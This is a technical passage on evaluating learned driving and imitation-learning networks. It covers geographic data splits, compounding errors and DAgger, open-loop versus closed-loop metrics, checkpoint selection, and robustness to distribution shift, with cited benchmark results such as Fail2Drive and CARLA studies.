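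A split by road needs a gap at the border between training and validation areas because cameras see well beyond five metres. *MapLightning* (2026) reports 2.1% overlap within five metres for the nuScenes split used for StreamMapNet, but StreamMapNet's own count, which covers everything within 30 metres of the car, is 11%. The KITScenes data set, introduced in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), keeps test scenes at least 50 metres from all others and training scenes at least 40 metres from validation scenes. Scenes that overlapped with the training and validation areas went into a separate set, which the mapping benchmark doesn't use.

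Splits by city are harder still. *CityGen* (2026) trains on the Singapore data in nuScenes and tests on the Boston data, so traffic also changes from left-hand to right-hand. Boston makes up 55% of nuScenes, which leaves less than half of the data for training. When Lilja and colleagues held out different groups of cities in Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored between 40.5 and 48.8 depending on the group. They recommend averaging over several such splits.

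What to hold out depends on where the car will drive. If a service runs only on streets it has already recorded, holding out whole drives is a fair test, and remembering a junction is useful until the junction is rebuilt. For a car sold to drive anywhere, the n in the hold-out bound is closer to the number of held-out cities than to the number of segments. With one held-out city, ε is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about performance in another city.

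## Why low validation error does not ensure good driving

Even held-out recordings from the roads where the network will drive show only the positions that a human driver reached. Once the network steers, its own errors take the car to other positions, and validation error doesn't measure how the network behaves there.

### How a small error grows

Under the earlier lane-keeping rule, the correct steering is −0.5 times the car's offset from the lane centre. In this example, each step moves the car sideways by the steering value in metres. An expert records hours of driving exactly in the centre, where the correct steering is 0. At an offset x, network A outputs 0.01 − 0.5x and network B outputs 0.01 + 0.1x. Both output 0.01 at the centre, so they have the same validation error.

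| Step | Offset with network A (m) | Offset with network B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 1.64 |

With network A, the car settles 2 cm off centre, where the correction cancels the bias. Network B steers an off-centre car further from the centre, so each error makes the next one larger.

Early stopping can't tell these networks apart, because it uses only their validation errors. A weight penalty wouldn't select network A either. Every slope fits these recordings equally well, so the penalty favours a slope of 0. With that slope, the car drifts 1 cm per step and is a metre off after 100 steps.

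Recordings of a less perfect driver would help distinguish the two networks. If the expert's offset varied with a spread of 5 cm, the mean squared error would be 0.0001 for network A and 0.001 for network B. But if the recorded steering also contained ordinary human slips of 0.1, these would add 0.01 to both figures and almost hide the difference.

### The T²ε bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step spent outside the lane. Let εₜ be the chance that the network would choose a different action from the expert at step t of a drive that the expert controls, and let ε be the average of these chances, so that they add up to Tε. For an expert who always does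 the same thing in the same situation, the argument has three steps:

1. Until the network first chooses a different action, it drives exactly as the expert would, at no extra cost.
2. The chance that this first difference comes at step t is at most εₜ.
3. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, which makes T − t + 1 in total.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

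For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 10. If each mistake added 1 to the cost and had no further effect, the extra cost would be only Tε = 0.1. The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step, so that 10% of drives go wrong immediately and each adds 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 5.

At ten decisions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds and 1,000 steps take under two minutes. Once a drive is longer than 1/ε steps, which is 1,000 here, T²ε is larger than T. The bound then guarantees nothing, because the total penalty for a drive can never exceed T.

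### When errors compound less

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth with T is partly a product of the analysis. The argument above uses Tε as a limit on the chance that a drive contains any mistake. This overstates the chance when mistakes cluster in the same few drives. Foster and colleagues limit the chance directly. It is the same whether the expert or the network is driving, because the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is then at most

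8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded drives, M is the number of different networks that training could produce, and R is the highest possible cost of a drive. If the only question is whether the car arrives, R is 1 and the length of the drive drops out. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, not T².

This result requires that one of the M networks reproduces the expert exactly and that the network uses the same weights at every step. Training must also minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the expert's action. With about a million possible networks, 10,000 drives, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014. A network with 250,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings. If each setting counts as a separate network, the bound falls below 1 only after about 44 million drives.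 In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not widen the gap to the expert after they put the rewards on a common scale.

### When errors compound more

Steering angle is continuous, and a network almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the earlier results therefore don't apply. They constructed problems in which the network's error while in control exceeds its error on expert data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, as with network B. This happens even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves, and even though the expert acts smoothly and predictably.

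The proof uses two systems that are indistinguishable in the recordings. Each has its own expert, whose actions would destabilise the other system. Any network that imitates well enough on the recordings therefore destabilises at least one of the two systems.

For stable systems, the result covers only networks that respond smoothly to the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. In some unstable systems, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error. A car's position in its lane is not stable in this sense, since a small heading error carries the car further off centre every second unless corrected. These results describe worst cases and don't show that errors grow this way on an ordinary road. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation works, with limited compounding of errors, if the expert's drives are spread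 widely enough over the possible states.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies, assuming that the expert can recover from limited disturbances. One is action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions and carries them out without taking in new observations. In stable systems, this prevents errors from growing exponentially, because the network reacts less often to its own errors. It also delays reactions to everything else, so a car moving at 20 metres a second that carries out half a second of actions travels 10 metres before it responds to anything new.

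The other remedy is to add random noise to the controls and record how the expert corrects it, which also works in less stable systems. Zhang and colleagues proved that noise of a fixed size is enough, without consulting the expert again after training.

### Recordings of recovery

Driving researchers used such recovery data long before this theory. Tampuu and colleagues describe how engineers can shift or rotate a camera image as if the car had left the lane centre, then pair it with steering that would bring the car back. Engineers can also mount cameras pointing left and right and label each camera's images with a turn in the opposite direction. These artificial deviations have been enough to stop errors from accumulating in lane-keeping, but the engineer has to invent the correct steering for situations nobody drove in.

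Real corrections avoid that problem, but Tampuu and colleagues warn that deliberately pushing a car off course may be too dangerous outside a simulator. Recovery data also covers only the kinds of deviation that engineers thought to create, so a network can learn to return to the lane centre without learning what to do after braking too late behind a lorry.

### Corrections where the network drives

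Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, to collect corrections for the mistakes a network actually makes:

1. Train a network on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the correct action for each of these situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the network that does best on validation data.

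The expert can also take control part of the time in the early rounds, when the network drives badly.

A second bound explains the benefit. Let ε now be the network's error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If control passes from the expert to the network one step at a time, each step adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. If an expert can always recover within five steps, u is 5 and the earlier figures give a bound of 0.5 instead of 10. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes this bound no smaller than the first.

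Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a linear model that steered from a small image of the track. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. When all the laps came from a human player, more laps did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The researchers trained both versions with a penalty on squared weights, which evidently did not make up for the lack of recoveries in the human laps.

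Foster and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no such interactive method can do better in every case than imitation with the log loss. The kart experiment probably doesn't meet the first assumption, since a linear model is unlikely to reproduce a human player exactly. DAgger's own guarantee also requires the loss to have a single bowl-shaped minimum, a condition that deep networks don't generally meet.

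DAgger requires an expert's time in every round, and someone has to let an unreliable network drive. Tampuu and colleagues point out that there are unlimited ways to fail. They describe two ways to reduce the human effort, asking for help only when a separate module indicates it is necessary and replacing the person with a conventional driving program. A program that has the exact position of everything is easy to provide in a simulator but not on a road.

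### Prediction error and driving in 45 networks

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well validation error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount and kind of data, the depth of the network, the loss and the regularisation. At up to 11 points in each training run, they computed the steering error on held-out recordings and then let the network drive to 25 destinations. The network controlled only the steering, while an automated expert set the throttle and brake.

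In a new town with new weather, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of successful trips was 0.39 for ordinary validation data from a forward-facing camera. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, leaving out the minus sign because lower error should mean more success. The correlation rose to 0.54 for validation recordings with noise added to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 for recordings from three cameras. All three figures cover only the better half of the networks by validation error. This fits the example of networks A and B, whose difference shows only in frames away from the expert's path.

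Changing the error measure also helped, even with the forward-facing camera alone.

| Error measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with an error above a set fraction of the correct steering | 0.64 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

Weighting the error by speed or summing it over successive frames did not improve on the absolute error. This was surprising, because a steady bias to one side should do more harm than errors that cancel out.

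Two networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Codevilla and colleagues traced a typical crash to a brief, large error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over thousands of frames. That doesn't explain all the results, however, because absolute error gives a brief, large mistake less weight than squared error does.

The study also compared regularisation settings.

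| Regularisation | Squared error, training town | Success, training town | Squared error, new town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| High dropout and altered images | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |

In the training town, the lower a network's validation error, the worse it drove. An engineer who chose the dropout rate by validation error there would have picked the network that drove worst in both towns. In the new town, validation error ranked all four networks correctly. Each percentage comes from 25 trials, so the difference between 92% and 76% is four trips and could be chance. The difference between 36% and 4% in the new town is eight trips and less likely to be chance.

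Across six such comparisons in each of two towns, the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases. The network with the lowest error relative to the correct steering, using a 10% threshold, was the best driver in 10. The same comparisons gave little evidence that recovery data helps. Success in the new town varied only between 4% and 20%, with no consistent pattern, as side cameras, steering noise or both were added to the training recordings.

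### Recent open-loop scores

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration could match the best published open-loop results on nuScenes, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The network had no camera input. Over a few seconds, a car mostly continues its present motion, so extrapolating that motion comes close to the recorded path. The top open-loop planner in the 2023 nuPlan competition also did badly in closed-loop tests.

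Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners tested both on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA that lowers the score for each offence, for example by 40% for hitting a vehicle. For seven planners, the distance between predicted and recorded paths was not significantly correlated with driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the ranks in its table give about −0.14. One planner, UniAD, had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score.

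The NAVSIM score for four-second plans tracked closed-loop performance much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The correlation was 0.83 for its progress component alone and only 0.45 for its collision component, partly because nearly all the planners scored above 98% on avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly barely lowers a four-second score, but over a whole route it can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

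The figure of 0.90 comes from eight planners with different sensors and designs, mostly tested once each. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats NAVSIM scores as proxy evidence and recommends at least one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts to the planner. It adds that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives, so a planner can lose points for waiting where the recorded driver overtook. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also treats open-loop scores as supplementary, because they can't measure how errors accumulate or how a planner recovers from them.

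Comparisons between different designs may understate how useful validation error is to an engineer tuning one network. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo on one family of networks, in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as more data and computing reduced open-loop loss. This result supports using validation error as a guide when scaling up a design, but it does not show whether engineers can use validation error to choose between checkpoints of a single run or between two random seeds.

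### Checkpoint choice in robot manipulation

The closest evidence on whether low validation error predicts good driving comes from robot arms. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) cites robomimic, a 2021 study of robot manipulation in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint.

Cowling's preprint, from October 2026, tests 82 checkpoints in 930 trials on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of network on 12 to 200 demonstrations and used 25 more for validation. He compared the networks by action error, the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions.

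Within each kind of network, those with lower action error succeeded more often, but the relationship was no stronger than the number of training demonstrations alone would predict. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, action error showed no relationship with success. Four SmolVLA networks trained with different seeds had action errors within about 1% of each other, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials each.

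The most common failure was that the robot arm never started moving. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's trials and 96% of Diffusion Policy's. Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved the arm. A policy that stays still can even score well on part of them, since holding still is the correct action during the pause before the first movement. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The inertia problem in driving networks is the same kind of failure.

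Among SmolVLA trials in which the arm started, lower action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Validation error may therefore help predict performance on the part of a task that the recordings cover. Cowling studied one task on one arm, in dimmer light than during the demonstrations, and ran only ten trials for most checkpoints. In a separate test under brighter light, Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light, so the change in lighting caused some of the failures to start.

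The preprint also reports a problem with using validation loss to decide when to stop training Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. These models learn by repairing demonstrations that the training procedure has deliberately corrupted, and their validation loss measures how well they make those repairs. This loss rose from the first saved checkpoint in every setting, while the error of the actions they finally produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Early stopping on the loss would have ended these runs after a tenth of the planned training, with an action error up to 41% higher than at the end. Some driving planners generate paths in a similar way, so it seems safer to monitor the error of their finished paths. Cowling considers action error a sound guide to when to stop, but ran trials only with final checkpoints and so could not confirm that stopping by this measure gives the best performance.

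Weight averaging is one way to depend less on the choice of a single checkpoint. After each update, the computer moves a second copy of the weights, say, 0.1% of the way towards the current ones, and the engineer uses this smoother copy. In 11 pairs of networks trained with and without averaging, Cowling found that action error differed by at most 1.5%. Most pairs also performed alike on a robot arm. In two Diffusion Policy pairs, though, the arm started in 12 of 20 trials with averaging and 2 of 20 without. The two networks in each pair came from separate training runs, so the averaging may not have caused the difference. Averaging takes extra memory and adds a setting to tune, and the averaged network still needs its own driving test.

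### Choosing checkpoints by simulated driving

The most direct remedy is to let each checkpoint drive in a simulator and keep the one that drives best. The comparison then includes the network's own errors, but Wang and colleagues note that testing takes hours per model in CARLA and that scores for the same model vary by about five points between seeds.

Choosing a checkpoint from only a few test trips is also unreliable. If 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and make 25 trips, the best observed rate will average about 93% by chance. It takes about 900 trips per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 80% and 85% at the 5% significance level. An engineer can reduce the total number of trips by using validation error to discard clearly bad checkpoints and testing only the rest. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on new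 routes.

A simulator also has to reproduce the situations that matter. If the simulated drivers always give way, a checkpoint that pushes into gaps will score well, and the engineer will select it because of behaviour that causes collisions on a real road.

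## Failures when deployment conditions differ from training

Even a checkpoint chosen for how well it drives in a simulator has driven only under the conditions its engineers simulated. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets in use. Compounding errors cause one kind of shift by taking the car to positions that no expert reached. Changes outside the car, such as new roads, weather, objects and behaviour, cause other kinds, which matter even when the network's own errors stay small.

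### Kinds of shift

Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs, and p(a | x) how likely an expert is to take action a in that situation. Either can differ between the training data and the road.

In the mildest case, deployment involves the same situations as training but in different proportions. Suppose a network's error is 0.02 on dry roads and 0.20 on wet ones, and 10% of the training data is wet. Its average error on that mix is 0.038. In a region where half of all driving is on wet roads, its average error is 0.11. An engineer can predict this from the validation set by measuring the two errors separately and weighting them by the new proportions.

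Reweighting fails when a situation never occurred in training, such as a deer on the road, because the validation set contains no errors from that situation to reweight. In a third kind of shift, p(a | x) changes, so the same view requires a different action. On an empty two-lane road, a car should keep right in France and left in Britain, and French recordings contain nothing that would correct a network deployed in Britain.

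A network that relies on a shortcut can behave very differently after a small change in the scene. The cue it uses may no longer indicate the right action, even if the right action given the whole scene stays the same.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Many tests in the CARLA simulator reuse the scenarios on which the networks trained, so a high score can come from memorisation. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes to measure how a change in conditions affects driving performance. The two routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic settings, but one contains a deliberate change. The changes fall into 17 classes that standard CARLA tests don't include, such as animals crossing the road or cars parked at odd angles.

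They ran seven learned driving networks three times on every route, using the networks' existing weights. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Driver | Main input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| ORION | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
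| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The average fall for the seven networks was 22.8%. The expert's small fall shows that the changed routes were solvable. It doesn't show that hand-written rules handle unexpected situations better, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

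They also took the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which deducts points for offences. This combined score is zero if a network fails every route. The next table shows how much it fell, on average, for the four networks that drove well on familiar routes.

| Change | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| An object that needs no reaction | Construction site beside the lane | 4.4% |
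| Something to brake for looks different | Animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Something to steer around looks different | Parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| The car must do something rare in training | Waiting at a blocked road | 53.6% |

The last figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In the pairs that tested blocked roads and pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route had no obstacle, so the changed route was harder as well as new.

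### What the networks reacted to

Construction sites gave the clearest evidence of shortcuts. TransFuser++ scored 33.2 on CARLA's standard sites and 0 when the main warning sign was missing. SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 75.7 to 56.1 after the same change. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern that the standard site makes in lidar data. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 without them, although the large sign was still there. It receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so better perception wouldn't have solved the problem. (With about six pairs per class, and fewer for each variant, these zeros come from a handful of routes.)

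When a wall blocked the road, usually one displaying a photograph of a road, the scores of all four stronger networks fell from about 100 to 0. TransFuser++'s lidar could measure the distance to the wall, but the network didn't stop. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road, TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its score and PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5%. With pedestrians walking ahead in the lane, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

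Changes to objects that required braking did much less harm. Two of the networks often detected deer and zebras as pedestrians, apparently because of their visible, upright legs, and braked for them, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. Snow or stickers on stop signs made no difference to three of the four networks. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its stop-sign offences rose from 6% to 33% of routes because CARLA penalised it for stopping further from the line than before.

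The study did not vary dropout, weight decay or the stopping point, so it shows which errors remain in trained networks but not whether those controls reduced them. It also tested only one set of trained weights per network, so some of the differences between networks may come from the training seed. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step, but they don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

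*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports Fail2Drive results for five more networks. The best, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of changed ones, so it failed five times as often on the changed routes. TFv6 succeeded on 93.3% and 70.7%, respectively. It had 69% fewer failures than TransFuser++ on familiar routes but only 25% fewer on changed ones. Newer networks do drive better in unfamiliar scenes, but they have improved more in familiar ones.

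*BLUE* also includes a small test of dropout. The paper adds a component to SimLingo that decides, frame by frame, whether the network should generate text before acting. Dropout in this component raised the success rate on the Bench2Drive routes from 74.7% to 76.2% with 128 hidden units and from 74.6% to 75.2% with 256. The second gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Ling and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on Fail2Drive, so the test does not show whether dropout helps on changed routes.

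### Networks that agree on every recording

The earlier two-input example of dropout shows why none of the three controls can rule out such failures. Suppose the first input is 1 when a warning sign is present, and the second is 1 when a row of cones is present. At every recorded construction site, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, a full lane change. On an open road, both inputs and the correct output are 0.

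| Weights | Both cues | Sign only | Cones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, −4) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first three pairs of weights fit every training and validation frame exactly, so validation error can't distinguish them. Dropout with a keep probability of 0.5 leads to the last pair, which gives the same output whichever cue is missing. This avoids the extreme outputs of 5 and −4, but the output, a third of a lane change, is still wrong. The correct output is 1 if the cones have blown away but the site is still there, and 0 if the workers have gone and left the sign behind. The recordings never show one cue without the other, so they can't determine which output is right.

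In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks with about the same error on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a shortcut lowers the error on held-out data, so the network with the lowest validation error has to use it. When training is underspecified, a network that uses the right cues can do as well as one that uses the shortcut, but chance determines whether training produces it.

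Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and then tested them on severely altered images, such as blurred ones.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
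| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly correlate with accuracy on altered ones. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate on every test, but its accuracy on images with changed contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. Ten networks trained to detect eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used for the training set. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues note that the procedures they studied included standard measures such as early stopping.

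### A bound on error in new conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, cite a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It limits a network's error in new conditions using its error in the old ones and a measure of how much the two differ. The full bound also has a third term. For a choice between two actions, such as braking or not, let e_old(h) and e_new(h) be the shares of situations in which network h chooses wrongly. Among all the networks that training could produce, let g be the one with the lowest sum of the two errors, and let λ be that sum. The argument has three steps:

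1. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree.
2. Let D be the largest difference, for any pair of possible networks, between how often they disagree in the old conditions and how often they disagree in the new ones. Then h and g disagree in the new conditions at most D more often than in the old.
3. In the old conditions, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

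Together these give

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + λ

Early stopping, weight limits and dropout mainly reduce e_old(h), the error on a test set from the training conditions. Suppose e_old(h) is 0.04 and the other two terms are 0.30 and 0.05, so the bound is 0.39. If regularisation halves e_old(h), the bound falls only to 0.37.

A strict weight limit can also affect the other two terms. It excludes some networks, which may lower D because fewer pairs of networks remain. But it may also raise λ by excluding the network that works in both sets of conditions. The earlier max-norm limit of 4 raised λ in this way when it excluded the weights that steer correctly by faint lane markings.

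For a large driving network, D may be close to 1, because this only requires two possible settings of the network that agree on all the old images and give opposite answers on all the new ones. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the actual error may still be small. The bound also treats each situation separately, so it does not include any errors that compound from one situation to the next.

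### Choosing a network for unknown conditions

If validation error in the old conditions is not enough to judge a network, an engineer might prefer to choose networks another way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing networks on seven collections of images. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the remaining one. For each training method they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

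The table shows average test accuracy for ordinary training. The last column excludes one artificial dataset, in which the relationship between a digit's colour and its label differs across domains.

| Basis for choosing the settings | All seven | Without coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Results on each training domain when training leaves it out | 63.8% | 68.7% |
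| Held-out images from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

The second method of choosing settings did worst, which is surprising because it imitates a change of conditions. Most of its deficit comes from the coloured digits, where accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 52.0% under the first method. On the other collections, the first two methods differ by less than a point. An engineer who doesn't know the new conditions can't use the third method, but its results suggest that better choices of settings could gain about two points. None of the eight specialised training methods in the study beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen.

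Validation error can also mislead early stopping. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports checkpoints with high validation accuracy that did badly in the test domain. The suggested reason is that the validation images contain the same misleading cue as the training images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real data sets on which models that scored better in familiar conditions scored worse in new ones. On such data sets, choosing a model by its score in familiar conditions misses the best models for new conditions.

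Results in familiar conditions are still useful despite these cases. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracies in familiar and changed conditions usually follow a single rising line across many models. The 12 learned networks with Fail2Drive results show much the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.96 between success on familiar and changed routes. But among the five that succeeded on 78% to 85% of familiar routes, success on changed routes ranged from 55.0% to 68.7%. PlanT 2.0 was the best of the five on familiar routes and the second worst on changed ones. Familiar-route results can therefore identify poor networks, but they are a weak guide to choosing between good ones. Checkpoints from one run, or networks with slightly different dropout rates, usually have familiar-route results this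 close.

Andreassen and colleagues also found a possible reason to stop fine-tuning early. Partway through, networks pre-trained on large data sets did better in new conditions than the usual line predicts, but this advantage disappeared by the end. A network can lose this advantage even while its accuracy rises in both familiar and new conditions, so an engineer would need results from shifted data to know whether stopping earlier helped.

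### Very large dropout in fine-tuning

One form of dropout has improved accuracy in new conditions without using any data from them. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four of the same image collections, dropping 90% of the features just before the output layer. They stopped training early and chose the other settings using held-out images from the training domains.

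Average accuracy in the unseen domain rose from 72.0% to 74.0%. Averaging the outputs of several checkpoints from one run without dropout gave 72.9%. A large image transformer gained less, from 70.5% to 71.4%. The comparison of drop rates for ResNet-50 suggests that the exact rate isn't critical.

| Drop rate | Average accuracy in unseen domains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 74.0% |
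| 95% | 73.5% |

Zhang and Bottou explain the gain with an example similar to the sign and the cones. If every feature predicts the training answers perfectly, gradient descent can reach zero loss using just one of them, and the network may never learn to use the rest. It then fails if that feature is missing in the new conditions. Dropout forces the network to use many features, including some that are redundant when all the others are present.

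Heavy dropout helps only if the network has already learned its features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a network from random starting weights, the best drop rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy in both familiar and new conditions. They argue that heavy dropout is compatible with fine-tuning because fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features in a nearly linear way. Creating new features, they argue, requires the whole network to change. Heavy dropout may therefore help driving networks that start from pre-trained image weights, but it probably won't help networks trained from scratch.

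Heavy dropout can also make the steering output too small. Having many redundant features removes most of this bias. For example, a linear model with a keep probability of 0.1 and 2,048 identical inputs, the number of features before ResNet-50's output layer, would still give 0.996 of the correct output. But if half of those inputs are missing in the new conditions, the steering angle is halved and the car leaves its lane. The reported gains are all for classification and would need similar tests on steering before anyone relied on them there.

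Penalties on the weights can also help in fine-tuning. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how fine-tuning on a small data set often improves accuracy on that data but lowers it on other data, because the pre-trained features change too much. Penalties borrowed from continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, protected those features while allowing reasonable accuracy on the new task. Such penalties usually discourage the weights from moving far from their pre-trained values, so ordinary weight decay doesn't give the same protection.

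### More varied data

Recordings can supply the answer that regularisation leaves open. Suppose an engineer adds construction sites with a sign but no cones, and others with cones but no sign, and the expert changes lane at all of them. The weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) no longer fit. A linear model can't fit all the recordings either. If each new kind makes up 10% of the sites, the best equal weights are 0.53, so a single cue produces about half a lane change. One extra rectified unit solves the problem:

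output = x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 1 when either or both cues are present, and 0 when neither is. More varied data may therefore require a more flexible network, and keeping a very strong weight penalty could reduce the benefit of that data.

Zhang and Bottou measured the effect in image classification by comparing two versions of ResNet-50 pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs. One was pre-trained with simple image changes and the other with a much wider range, including erased patches and mixtures of two pictures. After ordinary fine-tuning, the second version was more accurate in unseen domains, at 72.0% compared with 70.0%. The wider range also made 90% dropout more effective, since dropout added 2.0 points to the second version's accuracy and 0.6 to the first's. The wider range alone therefore improved accuracy by as much as dropout improved the second version.

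Andreassen and colleagues also found that the temporary advantage in new conditions was greater when the data were larger and more diverse. Size alone may do little. The 2019 driving networks did worse in a new town when trained on 100 hours of data from one small town than when trained on 10 hours. Broad pre-training isn't always enough either. SimLingo builds on a model pre-trained on images and text, yet its success rate fell by almost a third on the changed Fail2Drive routes.

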